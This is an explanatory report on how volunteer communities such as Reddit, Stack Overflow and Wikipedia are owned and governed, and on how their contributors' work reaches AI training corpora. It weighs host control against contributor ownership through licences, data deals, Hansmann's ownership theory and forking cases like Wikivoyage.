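# Who owns and governs the volunteer communities that supply AI training data

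## What volunteers make, who controls it and how it reaches AI models

Volunteer online communities are websites whose text, ratings and rules come mostly from unpaid contributors. Reddit is a collection of discussion forums, and Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that anyone may edit, OpenStreetMap is a map made the same way, and Archive of Our Own holds fan fiction. Each site has a host, which is the company, non-profit or (for small sites) single person that runs the servers and controls the domain name and the accounts. The host is usually separate from the contributors, who write, edit, answer, rate or moderate.

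Developers of AI models have used text from these sites since the first large language models, and some now pay the hosts for it. This has given new weight to the old question of who should control a site that its users largely made. Hosts tend to defend their own authority. Some people want contributors to have a binding vote on a site's policies, or to own it outright. Others want a non-profit to hold it in trust, or see contributions as labour whose price the contributors should negotiate.

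### The kinds of unpaid work

The simplest thing volunteers contribute is writing. A Wikipedia editor might start an article on a river, or a Reddit user might explain why a certain boiler keeps failing. In a letter to shareholders in early 2026, Reddit said it had accumulated more than 25 billion posts and comments over two decades, and that its users add about as much text each month as all of Wikipedia contains.

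Some volunteers write answers to other people's questions. On AskHistorians, a Reddit forum, anyone may ask about the past, and people with expertise answer without pay. Gilbert (2026), one of the forum's moderators, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that every answer has to be comprehensive and that a good one takes time to write. Some answers are small pieces of research. *UQ* (2025) tests language models on 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. A Stack Exchange user solved one of these questions.

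Editing means changing what someone else wrote. An editor might correct a date in a Wikipedia article, add a missing citation or undo vandalism, and the corrected text may then also appear in Google's search results. Not every editor is a volunteer. Li, Ajmani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Tensions, Norms, and Directions in the Extraction of Online Volunteer Work*, point to an influx of corporate editors on OpenStreetMap, who come from companies that use the map and have different contribution patterns from volunteers.

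A Reddit user can rate an answer in a second by clicking the up arrow beside it. The vote moves the answer higher on the page, where more people see it and can vote for it. Gilbert complains that this system rewards early contributions over good ones. AI developers nevertheless found the votes useful for filtering by quality.

Moderators are contributors who can remove posts, ban users and set rules in one community. On AskHistorians they delete jokes, bare links and two-line replies, partly so that quick responses don't crowd out careful answers that take longer to write. Much of this work is invisible to the public because Reddit records moderators' actions in private logs that normally only a forum's own moderators can read. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) obtained such logs for *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, but even these leave out moderators' discussions with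 each other and their replies to users' messages. An AI developer that copies a forum therefore gets pages without the spam, but hardly any record of who removed it.

Hosts know how much they depend on volunteers. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to investors, Reddit warned that a small number of users contribute a large portion of its content, and that they might leave and encourage others to follow. It also listed its reliance on volunteer moderators as a business risk.

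### Ownership, governance and three levels of decision

Ownership combines the right to control an organisation with the right to take what it earns after costs. Governance is who makes which decisions and by what procedure. Governance is shared when formal rules give contributors a binding part in decisions, such as electing a board or ratifying a policy. A website that only collects suggestions from contributors does not have shared governance.

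The two rights in ownership, control and a claim on earnings, can belong to different parties. According to Reddit's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to stockholders before its annual meeting, chief executive Steve Huffman controls 76.1% of the voting power. About six percentage points of that come from his own stock and options. The rest comes from shares owned by Advance, a family-held media group, and the Chinese technology company Tencent, which he votes under irrevocable proxies, with limited exceptions. Advance owns roughly a fifth of Reddit's shares and is entitled to whatever they earn, but Huffman casts the votes. In a non-profit, the board has control, but nobody may take the surplus for personal gain.

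Whether contributors "govern" a site also depends on which decisions one means. It helps to distinguish three levels of decision.

Volunteers often decide the rules inside a single community. Each Reddit forum has its own moderators, who decide its rules, who may take part and what stays online. AskHistorians, for instance, has its own policy on AI-written answers, with an appeals procedure. Wikipedia's editors write most of the rules about sources and content for their own language edition. On Reddit, moderators hold the power and ordinary members may have none, so volunteer control is not the same as democracy.

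**Platform-wide policy** covers what no community may allow, how the software ranks posts, and what outside programmers must pay to fetch data through the site's API, the interface that programs use. On Reddit, the company decides all of this. Li, Ajmani and colleagues note moderators' long-standing complaints that the company ignores their suggestions and needs. Reddit does consider the consequences of its decisions, and its quarterly report mentions the bad publicity that followed its API changes in May and June 2023, but it is still free to make such changes.

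**Disposal of assets.** This covers selling a site, closing it and licensing its content to an AI developer. Contributors seldom decide any of these. When Stack Overflow was sold for $1.8 billion in 2021, the people who had written its answers had no vote. Reddit needs the consent of Advance for a change of control or a liquidation, and Advance also names two of the eight candidates for the board. Stockholders elect all eight directors every year, but the Class B shares held by founders and early investors carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one. Class B makes up about a quarter of the stock and has 78% of the votes. Moderators get no vote for their work, though they can buy shares and vote them like anyone else.

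A contributor can thus have a lot of power over a forum but none over the company that might sell its archive. Some people describe Reddit as self-governing and others as a company run by one man, and both may be right, because the first group is describing the forums and the second the company.

### What a contributor agrees to

The author of a post normally owns the copyright in it if it shows some originality. In the European Union the bar is low. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a legal guide for researchers who collect social media data, cites a ruling that even an eleven-word extract could qualify. A host therefore needs permission even to display posts, and gets it through the user agreement that people accept when they join.

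Under a typical platform licence, the author keeps the copyright but gives the host nearly every right that goes with it. Reddit's terms, as quoted by the news site The Stack shortly before the company's 2024 stock market listing, grant it a "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable license" to copy, modify and distribute what users post, in current and future media. Because the licence is non-exclusive, authors can publish the same text elsewhere. Because it is royalty-free, Reddit owes them no royalties. The right to sublicense matters most for AI, because it lets Reddit pass the rights on to another company without asking the author. Users also "irrevocably waive any claims and assertions of moral rights or attribution", so a licensee need not name them. Users in Britain and the European Economic Area accept the same clause.

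Stack Overflow and Wikipedia both use CC BY-SA, an open Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text, commercially or not, if they credit the author and release any adaptation under the same terms. Stack Overflow's terms, as *UQ* quotes them, require that "all such Public Content must have appropriate attribution". Stack Overflow's *What is the license for the content I post?* lists version 2.5 of the licence for contributions before April 8, 2011, version 3.0 for those up to May 2018 and version 4.0 since then. Stack Exchange, the company behind the network, says it originally chose the licence to give the content "back to the community".

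The host still writes these terms and can propose new ones. In 2015 the company wanted to move code snippets to the MIT licence, a more permissive one common in software. It delayed the plan after a backlash and later shelved it, according to *Stack Exchange*, a page by Archive Team, a group that preserves websites. Stack Overflow's terms also contain a separate grant that allows the company "to commercially exploit such Subscriber Content". Contributors have argued since 2023 about whether this is a second licence, for the company alone, that would let it sell the text without having to give credit, or merely restates rights the company already has under Creative Commons. The text supports either reading. Older posts are harder still to interpret, because terms from before 2018 tied the company's own licence to providing its services.

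Contributors cannot revoke either kind of licence. ITPro reported that some Stack Overflow users who tried to delete their answers after the company's deal with OpenAI said the site had suspended them. Under the site's terms, users "cannot revoke permission" for the company to keep publishing their posts.

Neither licence helps contributors influence what AI developers do. Reddit contributors leave the decision to one company, while Stack Overflow and Wikipedia contributors give everyone permission, including companies that did not exist at the time. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) describes the problem with open licences as part of a "Paradox of Open", in which open sharing can challenge concentrated power but can also feed it, because the firms with the most computers and customers are best placed to exploit free material. An open licence does limit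 the host, however, since anyone who buys the company gets the domain name, accounts and servers but not a monopoly on the existing text.

Oh and colleagues explain that under European law, a host that has invested substantially in assembling or presenting a collection may have a database right in the whole, even though it doesn't hold the copyright in any of the posts. This gives the host some legal control over the archive, independent of any agreement with its users.

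### Four routes into a training corpus

A training corpus is the text or other data an AI model learns from. Volunteer work enters a corpus by four main routes, and the same sentence may enter by several of them.

**Free bulk download.** The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, publishes complete copies of the encyclopedia that anyone may download. Developers therefore don't have to visit millions of pages, which also reduces the load on the foundation's servers. Stack Exchange has long published similar files, but since 2024 it has asked people who download them from its site to confirm that they will not use them to train a large language model. That request seems inconsistent with a licence that already permits reuse, and it shows that a host can make text less convenient to obtain even when it cannot use copyright to restrict it. Nobody is paid for these downloads. Developers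 save the most from them, but must still meet the terms of the open licence.

**Web scraping** programs visit public pages one after another and save what they find. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's enormous public archive of such pages. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) points out that a substantial portion of the archive comes from sites whose terms forbid commercial use or machine learning. It argues that a developer might still be in breach of contract even if courts hold that training is lawful under copyright.

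Reddit prohibits AI training on its data without explicit permission, while Stack Exchange's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids automated gathering only for uses that break its other terms or the content licence. In the European Union, research organisations have a right to mine text that they can lawfully access, and contracts cannot override it. Everyone else may mine public text unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable form, such as robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid. In 2025, Oh and colleagues considered it unclear whether these exceptions extend from collecting text to training a model on it. The host writes the robots.txt file, so in practice it decides whether to opt out for everyone who posts on the site. Scraping brings no money to the contributors or the host, and the host pays to serve the crawlers.

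**Paid access.** In a data licensing deal, an AI developer pays the host for its contributors' content, usually through an API that delivers it quickly and in an organised form. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Google licenses Reddit's content for $60 million. The host sets the conditions as well as the price. Reddit's policy bars licensees from using posts that users have deleted and from passing content to law enforcement agencies. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company published these rules partly because people thought licensees could do whatever they wanted. The rules give Reddit users some protection, but Reddit can change them.

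Non-profits sell access too. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation launched Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for organisations that need Wikipedia's data in high volume. Google was among its first customers. Since the text is free, customers pay for speed and reliability, and the money helps to run the foundation. In both cases the host is paid, but the people who wrote the text are not. Some contributors can earn money through other Reddit programmes, but Reddit's filing describes these separately from content licensing.

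Some volunteers contribute data specifically for AI. On Common Voice, a project of the non-profit Mozilla, people record themselves reading sentences aloud so that anyone can build speech recognition for their language. Tarkowski and Warso use it as their example of personal data that people share openly. These volunteers are also unpaid, but they know what their recordings are for, whereas someone who answered a programming question in 2010 could not have known that the answer would be used to train AI.

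Developers' descriptions of their corpora show how important these communities were to early language models. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, in 2019, by following links that Reddit users had posted, and kept a page only if the post had a score of at least three. Reddit's users supplied the selection, through millions of judgements that a page was worth reading, but the pages were mostly written by people who had nothing to do with Reddit. GPT-3, a year later, drew about 22% of its training mix from an enlarged collection of this kind and another 3% from English Wikipedia. The sampling rates are better evidence of importance than these shares, because OpenAI went through Wikipedia more than three times during training but used less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. Li, Hecht and Chancellor are referring to this reliance when they write that GPT-3 depended on both Wikipedia editors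 and Reddit users, though it depended on Reddit users more for rating pages than for writing them.

Commercial developers no longer itemise their corpora in such detail, so the best recent evidence comes from open corpora. Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the Allen Institute for AI released for research, lists Reddit posts and Wikipedia separately from scraped pages, which make up a much larger share. Reddit supplies roughly 3% of the tokens and Wikipedia well under 1%. A later version added Stack Exchange. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, includes only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, so it contains Wikipedia and Stack Exchange but not Reddit's posts. The hosts can often say little more about closed models. Reddit told its investors only that competing language models "may have been trained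 using Reddit content".

### Legal owners and boards

Whoever chooses the host's board indirectly chooses who decides on a sale or a data licence. The last row of the table describes a small cooperative that runs a server on Mastodon, a social network made up of many independent sites. A cooperative's members own it and usually have one vote each.

| Community | Legal owner | Who chooses the board |
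|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit, Inc., a listed US company | Stockholders; the chief executive controls 76.1% of the votes |
| Stack Overflow | Stack Exchange Inc., which the investment group Prosus bought in 2021 | Prosus, as owner |
| Wikipedia | Wikimedia Foundation, a US non-profit | The board itself, which fills some seats after a vote by contributors |
| OpenStreetMap | OpenStreetMap Foundation, a British non-profit company | The foundation's members, who join by paying a fee or by mapping regularly |
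| Archive of Our Own | Organization for Transformative Works, a US non-profit | The organisation's members, who join by donating |
| CoSocial | CoSocial Community Cooperative, a Canadian cooperative | The cooperative's members, with one vote each |

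## The case for leaving control with the host

Defenders of the host's control usually argue on practical grounds. Someone has to pay for the servers, answer lawyers' letters and settle arguments. Contributors accepted the terms when they joined, without being promised a vote, and those who dislike how the site is run can stop writing or start a rival one.

The best theoretical support for this position comes from Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he asks why investors own most large companies while farmers, customers and employees own a surprising number of others. He argues that ownership tends to go to whichever group can hold it at the lowest total cost to everyone.

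### Hansmann's two kinds of cost

Hansmann calls anyone who supplies a firm or buys from it a patron, including lenders, employees and customers. Reddit's contributors are patrons too, since they supply text under a user agreement and read the site. Nearly every firm belongs to one group of its patrons rather than to complete outsiders. An ordinary company is in effect a cooperative of the people who supply its capital. *The ownership of firms* (2018), antidismal's blog post on Hansmann's book, quotes his explanation that ownership by outsiders would "waste the opportunity" to make dealings with some patron cheaper.

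Patrons who don't own the firm must rely on a contract with it, and the firm may exploit them. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) lists the main ways this happens. The firm may be the only buyer in the area. It may know things the patron can't check, as when farmers in the early twentieth century could not tell what was in a bag of fertiliser and set up their own cooperatives to make it. A contract may run so long that nobody can foresee what it will be worth. Or the patron may have made an investment that is useless anywhere else, which economists call lock-in. Hansmann calls all of these costs of contracting, and they largely disappear if the patron owns the firm.

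Ownership also has drawbacks, because owners bear the risk of losses, have to monitor the managers and must agree with each other. Hansmann thinks the need to agree matters most, because firms go to great lengths to avoid disagreement among their owners. Farm cooperatives often handle a single crop, although handling several would spread the risk. Some leading law firms used to divide profits among partners strictly by age, which gave partners no reason to work harder but left them little to disagree about. Investors agree more easily, since a share of stock is the same whoever holds it and most shareholders want it to rise in value.

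The efficient owner is the group with the lowest total of both kinds of cost. For a firm with n groups of patrons, the total when group j owns it is

T(j) = O(j) + C(1, j) + C(2, j) + … + C(n, j)

where O(j) is what ownership costs group j, and C(i, j) is what contracting costs group i when j is the owner. C(j, j) is roughly zero, because a firm has little reason to exploit its own owners.

Suppose a website has only two groups of patrons, investors and contributors. In this invented example, the contracting cost is 4 for investors and 6 for contributors, and the ownership cost is 1 for investors and 5 for contributors. The host then starts selling the archive to AI developers, which no contributor foresaw, and the contributors' contracting cost rises from 6 to 9.

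| | Investors own | Contributors own |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ownership | 1 | 5 |
| Contracting cost of the other group | 6 | 4 |
| **Total before the data sales** | **7** | **9** |
| **Total after the data sales** | **10** | **9** |

Investors are the better owners at first, even though contracting is harder on contributors than on investors. After the data sales, contributors are the better owners. The two are equally good when the contracting cost for contributors is 8, because both totals are then 9.

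Nobody has measured these costs for a real site, so the example can't show who should own Reddit. But if the host in the example could make a binding promise about data sales that brought contributors' cost back below 8, investor ownership would again cost less, and the company wouldn't need to reorganise. Something like this happened in American life insurance. In the early nineteenth century, only companies owned by their policyholders could sell whole-life policies, because customers feared that investors would gamble with their premiums. Once states regulated insurers' reserves, investor-owned companies could sell these policies too.

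### Whether contributors would make expensive owners

Contributors are much more varied than wheat farmers. Reddit's contributors include people who posted twice in 2012, moderators who have worked on the site for a decade and marketers promoting a product. They would probably disagree about advertising, AI and who counts as a contributor.

Even moderators of the same forum disagree fairly often. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit forums over five years. About 13.5% belonged to cases in which moderators had made conflicting decisions. This figure probably overstates how often moderators disagree, since most of the forums were political or otherwise contentious, and almost half of the disputed decisions came from cases that involved a bot, where humans often just restored something that a filter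 had removed. The decisions were also about single posts, and moderators who disagree about those might still agree on larger questions, such as whether to sell the company.

Hansmann's work on franchises suggests that a community owned by its members may find it hard to expel them. Local shopkeepers often jointly own the hardware chains they belong to, but fast-food franchisees rarely own theirs. Hansmann's likely explanation is that a fast-food chain must be ready to expel a franchisee who damages its name, and firms find it hard to punish their own owners. Online communities have to expel people all the time. Wikipedia's volunteers ban each other without much trouble, however, so the difficulty may lie in expelling someone who has money at stake.

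Many contributors may not want to be owners. In *The Emergence of Democratic Firms in the Platform Economy*, Mannan (2022) consulted people connected with a Dutch platform for food delivery and cleaning, using a Delphi study, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions. The panel agreed that workers should have a voice in some operational decisions but was reluctant to give them financial rights such as shares. Mannan thinks Dutch industrial relations may have influenced the answers, and the study concerned paid workers, not volunteers. Still, the finding casts doubt on the assumption that people who want a voice in decisions also want ownership.

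Parts of Hansmann's theory count against host control. He finds that owners can benefit from ownership even if they hardly supervise the managers. Vulnerable patrons benefit mainly because nobody else owns the firm, so low turnout among contributors would not by itself make them bad owners. Hansmann also treats the prevalence of investor ownership as evidence of efficiency only where ownership can change hands easily. On websites it often can't, partly because the software gives founders unlimited power by default, an arrangement the media scholar Nathan Schneider calls implicit feudalism.

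The formula also leaves out people who have no contract with the firm. *The foundations of the "public organisation"* (Sacchetti and Borzaga, 2020) extends it to include them, and concludes that a firm whose activities impose high costs on outsiders may need several groups in control. An encyclopedia that millions of people rely on, including many who never visit it, might be such a case. But each added group makes agreement harder, and Hansmann considers that difficulty decisive.

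### Capital and legal liability

Hosts pay bills that contributors never see, and AI has increased them. In *We wrote a guide to help you get your wiki off Fandom* and other posts on the same blog, cook (2026) describes running Weird Gloop, a small company that hosts wikis about video games, including Minecraft and RuneScape. Without constant countermeasures, cook estimates, scraping bots would use about ten times as much computing power as all the company's other traffic combined. Many of the bots request old versions of pages, which take far more processing than current articles.

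Investors who have paid such bills for years understandably object when someone else benefits. Internet Brands, the American owner of the travel guide Wikitravel, argued that a breakaway site would unfairly exploit the millions it had spent, according to Skift, a travel news site. The volunteers could have replied that they had put in years of work. In Hansmann's terms, both groups had made investments that were hard to move, and he would give ownership to the group whose investment is more costly to protect by contract.

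The need for capital is a stronger reason to leave control with large hosts than with small ones. Weird Gloop handles tens of millions of page views and tens of thousands of edits a day with no outside investors or debt. A site that mainly hosts text can therefore get quite big without raising much money, though a video site would need more.

The host also takes on legal risk. American law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users write, but somebody still has to process copyright complaints, respond to court orders and pay for lawyers. Few volunteers would want to do this in their own names. A cooperative or a non-profit can be sued in place of its members, just as a company can be sued in place of its shareholders. Legal risk is therefore a good reason to have a legal entity running the site, but it is little help in deciding who should own that entity.

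### What volunteers get, and what money might spoil

Another defence of the host is that volunteers already get what they came for. In *What Motivates Wikipedians?*, Oded Nov (2007) asked 151 editors of the English Wikipedia to rate possible motives on a seven-point scale. Fun came first, with an average of 6.1, and ideology, such as the belief that information should be free, came second with 5.6. Career benefits scored below 2. However, editors with stronger ideological motives did not contribute more, so editors' stated motives may be a poor guide to how much they contribute.

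Recognition seems to work too, and it costs almost nothing. Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) took 200 of Wikipedia's most active editors and gave a randomly chosen half a barnstar, a small picture that editors award each other for good work. Over the next 90 days, the recipients were about 60% more productive than the others. In an experiment with about 4,000 newcomers to the German Wikipedia, Jana Gallus (2017) found that a symbolic award raised the share who were still editing the following month by 20%.

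Paying people can make them less willing to do something they would have done for its own sake, an effect psychologists and economists call crowding out. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments, most of which measured whether people carried on with a task once they were free to stop. Rewards for taking part reduced this persistence by 0.40 standard deviations and rewards for finishing reduced it by 0.36, while praise increased it by 0.33.

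Small payments may discourage volunteers the most. For *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent 180 Israeli high-school students out in pairs to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they raised, paid by the researchers, collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219. A contributor's share of a data licensing deal would be closer to the 1% payment. If Reddit equally divided the $60 million that Google reportedly pays it among its 25 billion posts and comments, each would earn about a quarter of a cent.

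Online communities show a similar pattern, but not for everyone. Yacheng Sun, Xiaojing Dong and Shelby McIntyre (2017) studied a shopping site that started paying its members for reviews. The payments discouraged members with many friends on the site, who had treated reviewing as a social activity. They wrote much less, and the total number of reviews fell even though members with few friends wrote more.

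All this is a fair argument against paying by the post, but a weaker one for leaving control with the host, because none of these experiments gave anybody a vote or a share in the organisation. Contributors may also be put off by the money that someone else is making. Cook reports that the rate of new editors triples on average when wikis leave Fandom, a commercial host that covers its pages in advertising, and attributes this to people no longer feeling exploited. The figures come from a competitor of Fandom, and a well-publicised move would attract new editors in any case, but they give no reason to think that volunteers are indifferent to who profits.

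### Whether the freedom to leave keeps hosts honest

Hosts can argue that elections are unnecessary because contributors can leave. A host that treats them badly loses the people who make its site worth visiting. If this worked well, contributors' contracting costs would stay low, and Hansmann's theory would support leaving control with the host.

Leaving control with the host did not work well at Reddit in 2023, when new API prices put several popular mobile apps out of business. Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rehab*, identified 9,125 people who had posted in forums about six of these apps, and compared their activity in the four months before the protests over the prices with their activity from August to November. The number active on an average day fell by 22%, and their comments fell by 16%. Among those who had publicly threatened to leave, the number active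 fell by 45%. The study had no comparison group of similar users who didn't use the apps, so some of these people might have left anyway.

Reddit as a whole was hardly affected. In the ten forums that the app users liked best, average daily commenters fell from about 127,200 to 126,700, well within normal variation. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that Reddit gained $16–18 million a year in advertising, because the old apps had not shown its ads. Lemmy, an alternative to Reddit, grew from about 1,400 active users to 69,000 in a month and then lost more than half of them. People who leave Reddit on their own lose the conversation they had there, so the threat to leave has little force unless a whole community goes together.

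Wikis are the best test of whether volunteers can leave a host, because their open licences let a community copy all its articles to a new one (a fork). Internet Brands took over the travel guide Wikitravel in the mid-2000s and later added advertising. Some German-speaking editors left in 2006 and founded Wikivoyage. In 2012 most of the remaining administrators decided to join them, complaining of too many ads, poor technical support and interference by the company. Volunteers in the wider Wikimedia community voted 540 to 152 for a new travel guide, which the Wikimedia Foundation agreed to host.

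The Daily Dot reported that Internet Brands staff tried to censor posts on Wikitravel about the plan to leave. The company also sued two volunteers, claiming trademark infringement among other things. The parties settled in February 2013, a month after the new site's launch. A volunteer who uses the right to fork may therefore need a lawyer, and these two were lucky to have the foundation's support.

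The editors who left Wikitravel for Wikivoyage did well. In *Core-Periphery Value Dynamics in Peer Production Community Systems*, Ross (2026) compared about 7,465 articles that existed on both sites, using edits up to September 2016. Nearly all of the most active editors had moved, while most occasional editors stayed with Wikitravel. Before the split, articles had been growing by roughly 10% a year. Ross's estimates imply that they then grew by about 9% a year on Wikivoyage and less than 2% on Wikitravel. Wikivoyage's articles also gained about two more formatted listings a year, such as those for hotels and restaurants. The study can't isolate the effect of losing the core editors, because the two sites also differed in advertising and management, but Internet Brands clearly lost editors it could not easily replace.

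Readers were slower to move. PhocusWire's *Wikimedia and Internet Brands end their legal wrangling* reports that when the lawsuit ended, Wikivoyage had about 27,000 English entries and Wikitravel 84,000. Occasional editors stayed at Wikitravel, and because they mostly start as readers, many other readers probably stayed too. By 2018, Wikivoyage had overtaken Wikitravel in pages and edits.

Wikivoyage also had an advantage that few forks can expect. Gyrovague's *Wikitravel editors abandon Internet Brands, join up with Wikipedia*, a blog post by a Wikitravel veteran, attributed Wikitravel's high Google ranking mainly to links from Wikipedia articles about places. Those links switched to Wikivoyage when it launched, as Gyrovague's *Free travel guide Wikivoyage comes out of beta* describes. The blog had confidently predicted that the fork would win, but noted that earlier revolts against Internet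 Brands had a mixed record. For example, frequent flyers who left its forum FlyerTalk for a rival had not reduced FlyerTalk's lead.

The Minecraft Wiki had no such help from Wikipedia when its editors debated leaving Fandom in 2023. HardwareSfera, a Spanish technology site, counted 42 votes for leaving and reported that Fandom's policy allowed links to a new wiki for two weeks at most. The old wiki would then stay up with no sign that its editors had gone. The editors expected it to outrank their new one in search results. According to PC Gamer's *Official Minecraft wiki editors so furious at Fandom's degraded functionality and popups*, Google hides duplicate pages, so they would also have to rewrite much of their own work to make it visible.

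Fandom argues that wikis benefit from sharing a web address. When it wanted to move wikis to its own domain from Gamepedia, another network it owned, it told their editors that the wikis might lose up to 40% of their search visibility by staying, or gain up to 70% by moving. Fandom made these forecasts in support of its own plan. If they were right, though, they would also show why a community can't freely leave its host, since the search ranking its articles earned belongs to the host's address.

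The Minecraft Wiki's discussion page (2023) records that its editors considered four hosts. They moved to one of them, Weird Gloop, on 24 September 2023. Anyone can still read and edit the old wiki, according to a history of it on Fandom. Cook says that about 85% of a wiki's traffic comes from Google, so a wiki that moves and does badly in Google's results will not reach most readers. The RuneScape Wiki, which left Fandom in 2018, recovered 95% of its traffic within a year, after what cook calls a large, sustained effort. By 2026 cook was telling editors that they would probably beat Fandom on Google if they publicised the move well, especially with help from the game's developers and popular YouTubers. A wiki about medieval pottery would not have the developers and YouTubers that Minecraft has.

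Forking can therefore discipline a host, but it requires an open licence, a united group of core editors and usually a powerful ally. Hosts could make forking easier. Weird Gloop's agreement with the Minecraft Wiki, for example, sets out what happens if the community leaves, mainly who gets the domain name. Cook believes this right to leave is the only rule that really matters, because a host that can lose the whole site has to behave. *Social.Wiki* (2026) proposes that new sites store users' data outside any one site, so that rival versions can keep sharing it after a split. Either measure would lower contributors' contracting costs while leaving the host in charge, so these are the best answer to the demand for contributor ownership, though few commercial hosts have offered anything similar.

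### When the terms change after the work is done

The main objection to host control is that contributors can only withhold future work. The host keeps what they have already given and may later use it in ways they would never have agreed to.

In the 1990s, computers could play music CDs but usually couldn't display the song titles, because most discs didn't contain them. Ti Kan and Steve Scherf created CDDB, an online database where users typed in the titles for everyone else. CDDB became a company. An electronics firm bought it in 1998, and it later took the name Gracenote. In 2001 Gracenote shut out music programs that had not bought a licence. Sony acquired it in 2008 for $260 million. The people who had typed in the titles had no say in any of this and got no share of the price.

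Volunteers did have a partial remedy, because early copies of the database were available under an open licence, and they used these to start a free replacement called freedb. But titles that people submitted later were only in Gracenote's collection, and most users never knew that their music player could use another database.

CouchSurfing's members could take even less with them if they left. The site let travellers stay for free in strangers' homes, and volunteers helped build it and restore it after a serious database failure in 2006. It had operated as a non-profit, but the American tax authorities refused it charitable status, and in 2011 it became a for-profit company with $7.6 million from investors. Its managers said they needed the money to improve the site. In 2020, when the pandemic halted travel, CouchSurfing began charging members in many richer countries, and those who didn't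 pay lost access to their accounts.

A competitor, BeWelcome, had existed since 2007, and anyone could join it, but CouchSurfing members could not take their references with them. These were the reviews from past guests and hosts that persuaded a stranger to let them in. Someone with fifty good references on CouchSurfing would arrive at BeWelcome with none. This is a very pure case of Hansmann's lock-in, because the longer people had contributed, the more they lost by leaving.

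One of Hansmann's own examples shows how patrons can escape lock-in. Bank of America created the credit card system that became Visa and licensed it to other banks. Some hesitated to join or expand because they feared Bank of America would exploit them once they had invested in the cards. Bank of America eventually sold the system to the banks that used it. They could insist on this because the network could not grow without them. CouchSurfing's members lacked that leverage because they had already written their references when the company changed hands.

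## The case that software, finance and law keep contributors out

CouchSurfing's members never got to vote on its conversion into a company. If Hansmann is right, that may be because they would have been expensive owners. Nathan Schneider, of the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks that hardly anyone running an online community has ever compared the costs of different owners. In *Governable Spaces* (2024), he argues that since the late 1970s software has given nearly all the power to whoever starts a community, and that investors and company lawyers later had their own reasons to keep it there.

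### A garden club and an email list

Schneider's mother is president of her neighbourhood garden club. The members elected her under bylaws that take up eight pages of a 38-page handbook, which also has chapters on hospitality and flower arranging. The club has had similar rules since the 1960s. When members disagree, they can check the bylaws for what to do next.

Schneider was running an email discussion group with 500 members and struggled to make it even as democratic as the garden club. The software had no way to hold an election or settle a dispute. He could organise a vote by hand, but the group had no rule about what counted as a decision, and he could have ignored a result he disliked. In *Implicit Feudalism*, a shorter essay on his university's website, he compares the experience to having a hand tied behind his back.

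In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Schneider and his co-author Seth Frey divide voice into effective and affective. Effective voice brings about a binding result by a known process, as when garden club members vote out their president. Affective voice is complaint or persuasion that those in charge are free to ignore. A Reddit post calling on a moderator to resign is affective voice even if it gets thousands of upvotes, and the moderator can delete it.

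Users can have a vote and still have little influence. In 2009 Facebook let its users vote on changes to its terms of service, but promised to follow the result only if 30% of them took part. Well under 1% did, and the company treated the vote as advisory.

The lack of an "election" button explains only part of the difference between an email group and the garden club. No program enforces the club's bylaws, which work partly because the club is a legally recognised non-profit. If a defeated president kept the club's money, the members could go to court. An email group usually has no legal existence, and its main asset is an account that belongs to the administrator.

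### From the spare bedroom to Reddit

Hobbyists set up the first online bulletin boards in the late 1970s, long before most people had internet access. A board ran on one person's computer, usually at home, and others dialled in by phone to leave messages and swap files. The operator owned the machine, risked legal trouble over what callers posted, and could end the community by unplugging it. One operator recalled lying in bed and guessing what callers were doing from the noises the computer made.

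Bulletin board operators thought of users as guests in their homes. The first specification for bulletin board software described the operator as a technician who might delete a message posted by mistake, but later programs gave operators detailed powers to censor and punish users. Users' one protection was that anyone with a computer and a phone line could start a rival board.

Schneider calls this pattern implicit feudalism. It is implicit because nobody proclaimed it as an ideal, and feudal because one person has complete power over each community, like a lord over a fief. Founders pass their authority to whomever they appoint. Members who object can leave or appeal to the company that owns the platform.

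Administrators and moderators also held control on Usenet and email lists. Usenet, which began in 1980, spread its discussion groups over many servers at universities and companies, so it had no single owner, but the people who ran the biggest servers reorganised the whole network in 1986. Users could vote to create new groups, but some server administrators refused to carry the groups that won. According to the documentation of the board that oversees Usenet's main groups, nobody can force a group's moderators to change their policies. Email list software, which spread from the mid-1980s, gave each list's founder control over who could join and post. Some lists have a charter that sets out members' rights, but only the moderators can enforce it.

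When Facebook introduced groups in 2005 and Reddit let users create forums in 2008, founders got the operator's powers even though the original reasons for those powers had mostly gone. The company pays for the servers, and since 1996 American law has shielded websites from most lawsuits over users' posts.

In *Social media's dial-up roots*, the historian Driscoll (2016) also traces many of social media's habits and technical structures to bulletin board hobbyists. But later programmers might have arrived at the same design independently. Somebody has to be able to delete spam on a forum's first day, when it has one member, and the easiest solution is to give that member the delete button.

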